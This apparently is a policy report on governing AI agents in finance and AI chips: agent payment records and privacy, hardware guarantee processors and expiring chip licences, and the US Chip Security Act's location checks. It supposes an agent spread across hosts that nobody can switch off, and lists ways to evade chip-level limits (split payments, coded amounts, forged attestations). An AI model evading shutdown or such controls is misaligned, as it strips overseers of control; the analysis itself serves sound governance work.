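Some large US banks have responded to the uncertainty by restricting outside agents' access to customers' accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in or make transactions, although customers can still give some providers read-only access. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account and is working with agent providers to ensure customers can trace money an agent has moved. JPMorgan Chase also plans to block agents.

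Banks have a fair argument for demanding these records. If a bank can't see the customer's instruction, it can't tell whether a disputed payment was an agent's mistake, fraud, or a purchase the customer regrets, and it may have to refund the payment in all three cases. But banks also have a commercial interest in the demand. The same banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, and requiring perfect records could keep out a competitor for those deposits.

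US law doesn't clearly settle the shoe dispute. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits customers' losses from unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts. But under the official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation, a customer who gives another person access is fully liable if that person exceeds her instructions, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting transfers from them. Regulators wrote this with relatives and colleagues in mind, and it isn't clear whether it covers AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, has warned that agents' payments may expose new gaps in the Act.

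If the rule for relatives did apply, an accurate record could hurt the customer. The bank could use her signed mandate as proof that she gave the agent access, and refuse to refund the extra $15 even though the agent broke her limit. Regulators are looking into whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

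*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post by Bank of England staff on the Bank Underground blog, says that whoever deploys an agent keeps legal responsibility for its actions. It is clear enough who that is when a bank uses an agent to screen payments, but less clear when a customer asks an agent to buy shoes and a technology company built and runs that agent.

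UK Finance, the banking trade body, argued in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that regulators should work out with industry how existing rules apply to agents instead of adding rules or guidance. Retailers seem to want more help. For *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the Payments Association surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers and found that far more were paying attention to the issue than felt they had the standards or guidance to act.

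A company can also choose to bear the loss when an agent makes an error. American Express says it will cover errors involving the AI agent in purchases through its own scheme, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. The customer then doesn't have to prove whether the agent or the shop misread the price. But American Express still needs some record of the customer's instruction, because otherwise anyone could blame an unwanted purchase on the agent. Its scheme lets customers set rules, such as buying a product if it costs less than $300, and these are easier to check afterwards than a conversation.

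### Privacy of prompts and purchases

A conversation with a shopping agent can reveal far more than a card statement. A customer might write, "Find me a flat I can afford on my own by June, and don't use the joint account." The bank needs to know which account she allowed and how much the agent could spend, but not that she seems to be leaving her partner. If every prompt went to the bank with the payment, customers would have good reason to object, and a thief who broke into the bank's systems would get their private conversations as well as their account numbers.

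But a record without the prompt may not settle the dispute. If the customer typed "$150 including delivery" and the agent wrote "under $150" in the mandate, only the conversation would show the mistake. A reasonable compromise is to give the bank the limits at the time of payment and keep the conversation elsewhere, under the customer's control, in case she needs it.

A customer can use a Merkle tree to prove her spending limit to the bank later without revealing her conversation with the agent. The agent's software puts the conversation, the spending limit, the shop and the amount in separate leaves, and the customer signs the root.

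The software has to hash each field together with a long random number, because a hash alone doesn't hide a short entry. An amount below $1,000 has only 100,000 possible values in cents, so anyone could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matched. The random number makes this guessing impractical, and the customer reveals a field's number only when she discloses that field.

Sello encrypts the contents of its receipts but leaves the hash of the authorisation token and the identifier of the shop's key visible, because the customer needs them to find and check the receipts. An outsider who read the log could therefore see that the holder of one token had dealt with a clinic, a pharmacy and a lawyer in the same week. The outsider wouldn't learn the customer's name, but a shop that knew her could look up the token she had used there. Giving the agent a new token for each purchase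 would make such links harder to find, but the customer would have more tokens to keep track of.

Privacy is one component of the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster list data minimisation, retention, deletion and use by vendors among the points a bank may consider. These privacy concerns can conflict with a demand for complete records. In many cases, a bank could satisfy both by encrypting the conversation and destroying the key once the period for disputes has passed (crypto-shredding).

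### Retention costs and small firms

The company that supplies the model may delete its copy before a dispute begins. Darinor's security blog post *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) gives 30 days as the default retention period for OpenAI's API, and OpenAI keeps no copy for customers with a zero-retention agreement. US customers generally have 60 days after a bank statement to report an error in an electronic transfer. If the agent bought the shoes on September 1 and the payment appeared on a September 30 statement, the customer could complain as late as November 29. By then, OpenAI's copy could have been gone for almost two months.

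The agent's operator therefore has to keep its own records. Darinor recommends recording what input the model received, why it chose a tool and whose authority it acted under, since ordinary logs often contain none of these. The software that runs the agent is a good place to collect this information because it handles every input and tool call, although the operator controls that software.

Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping these records. If each purchase produced 2 megabytes of conversation and web pages, an operator handling a million purchases a month would add 2 terabytes a month and hold 168 terabytes after seven years. At an illustrative cloud storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much would cost about $3,400 a month. If the operator kept the conversations and web pages for only six months and 1-kilobyte receipts for seven years, it would hold about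 12 terabytes and pay roughly $240 a month. The staff who secure the records, answer customers' requests and retrieve evidence for disputes would probably cost far more.

Those staff costs are harder on small firms. A community bank may have nobody who can check a mandate or a quote, so it would buy the service from a vendor and have to trust the result. The OCC tells examiners to consider a bank's size and complexity, which should protect small banks from demands designed for JPMorgan. But a customer of a small bank can lose just as much to a faulty agent, and thieves may prefer banks with weaker checks.

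Small shops would have the most trouble with signed receipts. Each would need to protect a signing key, replace it if it was stolen, and support whichever standards its customers' agents used. A payment processor could sign for thousands of shops at little cost to each, but it would normally see that the customer paid $165, not which shoes the agent ordered or what the shop had quoted for delivery.

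## Chips that enforce usage rules: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and offline licences

A bank or card network can block an AI agent's payment only if the payment passes through its systems. Some researchers want to build rules into AI chips, so the rules apply wherever the chip goes and whoever runs it. They are mainly concerned with powerful AI models, not payments. For example, they want governments to be able to prove to each other that nobody is secretly training a model above an agreed size. A financial regulator might hope to use the same hardware to limit what an agent can do with money.

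*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-protected enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small separate processor that would check the chip's work against agreed rules and could stop it. The enclosure is meant to withstand an owner who opens the server. Nvidia's existing GPU attestation reports which firmware is running, but it does not monitor the chip's work, and its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

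### A training run under a guarantee processor

Suppose a bank trains a fraud-detection model on 1,000 chips, under a rule that no training run may exceed 10^25 arithmetic operations without a licence. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, thirty days of training takes about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit. The bank wants to prove that it stayed under the limit without showing anyone its model or its customers' data.

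Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would ideally place the guarantee processor on the path by which data and instructions enter and leave the chip. It could then draw on:

- the contents of the chip's memory, including the model's weights;
- the instructions the chip receives, such as an order to multiply two tables of numbers;
- the data that chips send each other;
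- the chip's own counters of the operations it has performed;
- its power consumption, which is hard to fake without altering the hardware.

Combining several of their suggestions, the training run might go like this:

1. The bank restarts every chip to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. The bank's software declares each operation as the chip performs it.
3. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations to check the declarations, and adds the operations to its count.
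4. When a chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor sends the count along with the data.
5. At the end, the guarantee processors sign "receipts" that describe which data went in, how the chips processed it and what came out. They combine these into one signed statement that the model took fewer than 10^25 operations.

Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guarantee processor powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. If the processor rechecked one operation in 192 at random, a bank that misdeclared 1,000 operations would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. The check would have to allow for small rounding differences.

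Adding up operations across many chips can count some of them twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the two chips had done only 3,000. To prevent this, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed. For a million chips, these counts would take up about 30 megabytes.

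The bank could also try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require a signed statement from an auditor who had inspected the data, or proof that the data was at least a few months old. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a 10^26-operation limit and a three-month delay. A developer chaining ten runs to reach 10^27 operations would need at least 30 months.

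Similar methods could check how many chips the bank linked together, which datasets it used, or whether it ran a required safety test. Each rule has to be precise enough for a program to check, and nobody has defined a "safe" model that precisely.

The hardware can either verify compliance or enforce it, depending on its configuration. If it only verifies, the bank can train past the limit but can't get a receipt showing that it complied. If it enforces, the guarantee processor blocks any operation that would exceed the limit. The chip's owner could control changes to the rules, or a group could. For example, an update might need signatures from any three of five governments. An owner could also make a binding commitment, a rule it can't cancel for a fixed period. A bank might commit for a year to run only models that its supervisor had reviewed.

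If someone opens the enclosure, sensors such as a wire mesh in the walls detect the break and trigger the deletion of all secrets, including the key that signs receipts. The system could also destroy the chip by sending a surge of voltage through it, permanently altering tiny fuses in its circuits, or igniting a reactive material on its surface. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

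The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the walls must let air or liquid through without leaving room for an attacker's tools. Technicians also need to get inside to replace failed parts. Petrie and Aarne judge that a government could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today. Seals and cameras that reveal tampering afterwards would be easier to install, and might be enough for a bank that only has to prove how it used its chips and is willing to admit inspectors.

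### Licences that run out

Offline licensing is a simpler control, in which a chip stops or slows down unless its owner regularly obtains a signed licence. It relies on expiry because an owner could block a shutdown command but can't forge a renewal.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed doing this through firmware. Nvidia's H100 appears to have the necessary security features already, and Petrie estimated that existing chips could potentially support such licences within a year. However, someone who defeats a single firmware check can unlock the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of independent "security blocks" across future chips. Each block works as follows:

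1. The block generates a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever issues licences.
2. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as routing data from one part of the chip to another.

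The nonce prevents the owner from using one licence twice. The block stores only a public key, so it holds no secret for an attacker to steal. The messages can travel by any route, including on a storage device carried into the building, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

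The blocks would take up little space. Petrie starts from a published circuit for checking signatures that has about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors each, and rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. For a chip with 10,000 blocks:

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5% of an H100

This assumes that a share of the transistors takes up the same share of the chip's area, which is good enough for a rough estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Even if that protection tripled the size of each block, the blocks would take up only 1.5% of the chip in total. The bigger obstacles are the years of design work and the need for a chip maker's cooperation.

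Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which seems too low for a chip this size, since 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. That is still a tiny file, but a bank that keeps its servers disconnected from outside networks would want to be sure that it contained only nonces.

Nobody can change the public key after manufacture, so anyone who broke its signature scheme with a quantum computer could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some that use post-quantum signatures and some that compare stored secret numbers without cryptography.

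Some versions slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. An agent that usually needs 10 seconds of GPU time to read an invoice would then need almost 17 minutes.

### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify claims about them and seven enforce rules. Several have more than one rating because a simple version is ready and a stronger one isn't. The table gives examples:

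| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, locating chips by signal delay, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, guarantee processors, hardware off-switches, attestation that withstands a government's attacks |
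| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, limits on links between chips built into the chips |

Most of the mechanisms that are ready either monitor chips from outside or work through ordinary administration, such as a cloud company closing an account. Nearly everything that would enforce a rule inside the chip still needs research. The ratings are Ansari's reading of published work, so a chip maker or government could have made more progress in private. Part of Ansari's caution about attestation looks out of date, because it rests on a 2025 statement that Nvidia's confidential mode did not support several GPUs at once. The mode now supports eight GPUs in one virtual machine, though the largest training runs use many thousands.

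Existing chips are a weak starting point for enforcing usage rules. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that whoever controls the server can reset or forge its counters. They propose sending the GPU timed puzzles instead, such as a large matrix multiplication. A late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else. This gives a statistical indication of how heavily the chip is being used, but no information about a payment.

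Ansari quotes an estimate by Aarne and others that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms in general, and that wide use would take about 4 more years. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, so a project that started in December 2026 would reach wide use between mid-2032 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate that new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old in frontier AI development. They think adding parts to existing servers could take 2 to 4 years if it went smoothly, perhaps by replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers.

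Waiting could make the rules harder to impose. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which makes it easier for governments to require new features. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that advantage erodes by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036.

Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which would test one of the guarantee processor's sources of evidence. But Ansari found that, as of April 2026, nobody had manufactured the guarantee processor or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne had wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely.

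By one estimate, an outside research team would need $10 million to $100 million to build a working system. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute funded a round of feasibility research. A later call by the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and attack tests.

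Defence funding may help solve some of the same problems. MMEC (2026), a microelectronics consortium, describes GUARD, a project to prototype a secure GPU for military and commercial use. The project aims to protect the GPU from outside interference, and a guarantee processor would need the same protection. However, the factsheet doesn't describe any rules about how owners may use the chip.

### Could a chip enforce "no transfers above £10,000"?

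In the invoice case, the agent's decision to pay £48,000 leaves the GPU as a series of numbers, each standing for a token. A program on the server's ordinary processor turns the numbers into text, and another turns the text into an instruction to the bank. Inside the GPU, writing "£9,000" takes the same kinds of multiplication as writing "£11,000", and nothing in the arithmetic marks either as a payment.

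Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this limit in general terms. A guarantee processor can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only if their computations differ technically, and it can't detect what people do with the results. Their example is a search for security flaws in software, which looks the same whether someone intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

There is a reasonable counter-argument. The guarantee processor can run ordinary programs and could read everything that leaves the chip, so someone could give it the model's list of tokens and have it scan the text for large payments. This might well catch an honest mistake, such as an agent that writes £48,000 instead of £4,800. As a firm limit, it would fail in several ways:

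- The agent might write "pay invoice 1182" and leave another program to look up the amount.
- It could make five payments of £9,600, which add up to £48,000.
- The text might not be an instruction at all. A report on last month's payments would contain plenty of large sums.
- A dishonest operator could have the model write amounts in a code that the scanner didn't recognise.
- A person or an ordinary payroll program could send the money without using an AI chip.

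The chip could more plausibly enforce conditions on the software. Petrie and colleagues describe "controlled deployment", in which a model runs only on approved hardware and with required safeguards. One safeguard could be a gateway like the one in Proof of Execution, set to reject any payment above £10,000. The guarantee processor could encrypt the model's answers so that only an attested copy of the gateway could read them. The gateway would then enforce the limit, and the chip's encryption would prevent the agent from sending instructions around the gateway.

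A bank can apply the limit directly because it receives the amount and the payee's account as part of every instruction. It can also add up the day's payments, whether they came from one chip, fifty chips or a member of staff. The two places suit different rules:

| Rule | At the chip | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved software | Yes, if the guarantee processor works as planned | Only if the bank demands attestation |
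| Run only with a valid licence | Yes | Only if the bank demands proof of the licence |
| Stay below a set amount of computing | Yes | No |
| No single payment above £10,000 | Unreliable | Yes |
| No more than £10,000 a day from one account | Unreliable | Yes |
| Pay only approved suppliers | Unreliable | Yes |

The bank's limit has gaps too. A company with accounts at three banks could send £9,600 from each, and payments from a cryptocurrency wallet don't go through a bank. For wallets, the code that signs transactions can apply the limit, as Turnkey's does. Both checks work because they control a step the payment requires, either the bank's transfer or the wallet's signature.

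The bank could still use a guarantee processor as a source of evidence. It could require a receipt showing that the approved model and gateway had produced the instruction, but only for payments above £10,000. Like any attestation, the receipt would reveal a swapped model but not a hidden instruction in an invoice.

### Arguments over rules built into chips

The best argument for chip-level rules is that they stay with the hardware. A bank's limits apply only to its own customers, and a cloud company can close an account but has no control over a server in someone else's building. A chip that needs a licence still needs it after it is stolen or smuggled abroad. Petrie's security blocks would be especially useful against theft, because their allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chips wouldn't work after a thief unplugged the server to move it.

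Licences might also help stop an agent that no one person can switch off, such as a version of tee_hee_he spread across many independent hosts. A licence issuer could refuse to renew the licences for the hosts' chips if it knew which chips they were, but this would also stop everything else running on them, possibly including other customers' work. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models, which would let the issuer withdraw approval for one agent without stopping the chips' other work. The blocks would have to recognise which model was running, and Petrie has not designed such a version.

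These controls could also benefit chip makers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments might allow sales to more countries if they could check where chips were and what people used them for.

Older chips are a weakness because new hardware features can't be added to chips already in use, and firmware can add only some of them. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. An invoice agent needs much less computing power and could run on old chips for far longer. Petrie and colleagues concede that their system could govern only the most computing-intensive AI. A regulator could require banks to use newer chips for certain tasks. Banks would presumably comply, but scammers would have good reason to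 keep their old hardware.

Many governments will object more strongly to the power that licences give the issuer, which could shut down another country's AI systems by not renewing their licences. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can't switch off a reactor remotely. If a country's banks relied on licensed chips to screen payments, a trade dispute could disrupt their payment systems.

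Petrie and colleagues would spread the power among several governments, but the details matter a great deal. Suppose five governments can sign licences:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that can stop a chip | Governments that can license a chip against the others' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Five | Any one |
| Three of five | Three | Any three |
| Five of five | One | None |

A low threshold protects banks from a hostile government but makes it easier for one government to license chips that the others want stopped, and every threshold leaves at least one of these problems.

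Another reply is to give every chip a baseline set of uses that nobody can revoke. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing small groups of chips to run freely, or allowing particular programs that the authorities have signed as safe, which could include a bank's payment-screening model. But if someone later found a dangerous flaw in the baseline, the authorities couldn't reliably correct it, because owners could decline the update. Alternatively, governments could use guarantee processors only for verification, which Petrie and colleagues say would give them no new coercive power. A bank's systems would then keep running during a dispute, but misused chips would keep running too.

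Banks worry about accidents at least as much as about hostile governments. Suppose a bank's chips have just received an allowance that lasts seven days at normal load, and the licensing service then fails for ten days. The chips stop for the last three days. If a power cut on the second day resets every allowance to zero, they stop for eight days. Petrie's blocks count operations instead of hours, so a month-end at twice the normal load would use up the allowance in three and a half days.

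To handle outages, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and planning other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links. The issuer would also keep backup copies of its signing keys in several places, because losing every copy would disable the chips permanently. Longer licences make an outage less likely to stop the bank, but they let a misused chip run longer after the issuer has decided to stop it. None of these measures helps if the blocks have a design flaw that shuts down properly licensed chips.

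A chip that runs out of allowance could also cause payment errors. If some blocks ran out before others, the chip might briefly produce wrong numbers instead of stopping cleanly, and a fraud model could approve payments it should have flagged. If the chip stopped after the agent had sent a payment but before the agent had recorded it, the agent might pay the supplier again after restarting. The agent's software should therefore check that enough allowance remains to finish an invoice before starting it, and pass the invoice to a member of staff if not.

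## Requiring verification by law: the US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is an American bill about smuggled AI chips. It is a useful precedent for finance, though it contains no rule about banks, payments or financial records, because it shows what happens when a legislature tries to require verification of AI hardware. Ansari found that AI policy in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom has relied on companies' own figures for the computing they use, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures.

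The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Ansari points out that these controls depend on officials knowing where a chip goes after its sale, but give them no way to find out. A buyer in a permitted country can ship the chips on to China. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia's chief executive conceded at a hearing on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

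### From a House bill to the defence act

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, led the group. Foster had earlier described to Reuters a broader plan to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

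Later in 2025 Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The attempt evidently failed, because the Chip Security Act was still awaiting a committee vote the following March, when FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to support it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved a revised version.

The defence bill offered a faster route, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) described plans to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the Senate's version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on December 3.

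The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on December 8. The bill includes all three chip bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). On December 9 the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for a final vote, so it was not yet law.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main duty in the March version of the Act. Within a year of the Act's passage, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and it must use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Negotiators may have changed these terms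 since March.

### Inspections, company attestations and pings

The bill doesn't prescribe one technology, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds of check that could satisfy it. A "company attestation" here means a written assurance from a company, not a statement signed by hardware.

| Check | What it provides | Main weakness |
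|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An inspector's report that the chips were at the approved site that day | The owner can prepare for an announced visit |
| Company attestation | A written statement that the company may have to answer for | The company may lie, or may not know where a reseller sent the chips |
| Ping | A signed reply from the chip, with the time it took to arrive | The chip needs a connection, and its key must be safe |

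According to Rehman, any one of these can be enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the March version describes inspections as "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The objection seems sound, because a company that had sold some of its chips could borrow replacements before a scheduled visit. Similarly, a bank that knew when its supervisor was coming could put the audited model back on its server the night before.

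Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 GPUs but 500 are missing. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 60 are present is about 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the inspector has a better than 95% chance of discovering that something is wrong. A smuggler could defeat a check of labels alone by sticking the right serial number on another chip. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes a cryptographic challenge as part of Foster's plan. This would expose the substitute, because only the genuine chip could sign the inspector's nonce.

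Inspections also suit computers with no outside connection, which can't answer a ping. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites this as a reason to keep the options flexible. Banks that isolate their most sensitive systems would probably want the same flexibility.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A ping can limit where a chip is because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a company has permission to use 1,000 GPUs in Singapore. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, could check one of them as follows:

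1. The landmark, also in Singapore, sends the GPU a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The GPU signs the nonce with a key that never leaves the chip, and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance from which the reply could have come:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

The division by two allows for the journey in each direction. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre and 300,000 in a vacuum. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds, the two limits are:

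200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km

The landmark should use the larger limit unless the signal is known to have gone by fibre. Radio travels through air at almost the speed of light, which is why some high-frequency traders send their orders by microwave.

Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A GPU that replies in 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in Hong Kong, but it could be in Jakarta, which is about 900 kilometres from Singapore. More landmarks would narrow the area, because the GPU has to be within the distance limit for every one of them.

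A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the GPU could be in Hong Kong or in Singapore behind a busy network. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the method can confirm that a chip is nearby but can't prove that it is far away.

The method's precision depends on how quickly the chip replies. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. Each extra millisecond that the chip spends preparing its reply adds 100 kilometres to the fibre limit. A full TPM quote would be far too slow. At 300 milliseconds, the figure Sakurai cites for a virtual TPM, the limit would be 30,000 kilometres, which is more than the distance between any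 two places on Earth. The chip could instead agree on a secret with the landmark beforehand and answer each ping with a quick hash that includes the secret.

A smuggler can't defeat the check by leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to relay the messages, because the signal would still have to travel to the chip and back. But if the smuggler extracted the chip's key, that computer could answer by itself while the chip worked in China. The 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors showed that physical access, which a smuggler has, can be enough to forge attestations.

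A successful ping shows that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at one moment. It doesn't show who is using the chip or anything about the workload, such as which model is running or whose data it is processing. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Singapore over the internet, and every ping would still succeed. Huizenga (2026) drafted an amendment in June that addressed this by asking officials to look for ways to detect chips that had been illegally "accessed" as well as diverted.

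In the invoice case, a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in London would show only that the GPU was within 1,000 kilometres. That range includes Berlin, so the company's bank could not be sure the GPU was in Britain. A more precise result could help if the bank had promised to keep customers' data in the country. Neither result would show whether someone had swapped the agent's model or who had approved the £48,000.

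### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also argued that the technology should be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. It also says that working prototypes already exist on Nvidia's H100.

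The associations have a point about scale, because a prototype on a few chips doesn't show how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce. If network faults made one chip in a thousand appear to be in the wrong place each month, a million exported chips would produce 1,000 false leads monthly, and each could require a phone call or a visit. But the error rate could be measured during a gradual introduction, without waiting for a perfect system.

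In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately disagreed with the association. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster said that they responded to the bill's technical measures with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster is one of the bill's sponsors and has an interest in showing that it would work, so his account alone doesn't settle the matter.

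Nvidia's public statements and products provide better evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", which is a weaker claim than saying it could meet the bill's requirements. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses data from servers and signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

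On November 30, 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software will verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that Nvidia will send inspectors to sites. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

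These steps make it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for cooperative customers. Smugglers, however, can disconnect a chip or refuse to run the software, leaving the system with no location to report. A missing report might mean theft, but it might also mean that a fan has broken or the server is in storage.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It judged the possible methods by whether an outsider could verify the result, and by their accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections ranked highest, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and asking owners to mail chips in.

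CSET recommends using pings to find suspicious cases and inspectors to investigate them. Pings are cheaper than inspections and easier to extend as the number of chips grows. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to its significant shortcomings. This modest endorsement supports the bill mainly as an aid to enforcement, and officials would still have to investigate suspicious results and act on them.

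Much of CSET's advice concerns who should do what:

- Companies should at first choose their own methods, so that they can test them. BIS could then require the ones that worked.
- One body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times, and report any that are elsewhere. It could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.
- A third party certified by BIS should run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

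If each owner were responsible for reporting its own chips, a chip could disappear from the records after two or three resales.

### China's suspicion of backdoors

China has treated proposals to track chips as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to get into or control a system) in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches". A year later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported Beijing's objections to the plan to add the chip measures to the defence bill.

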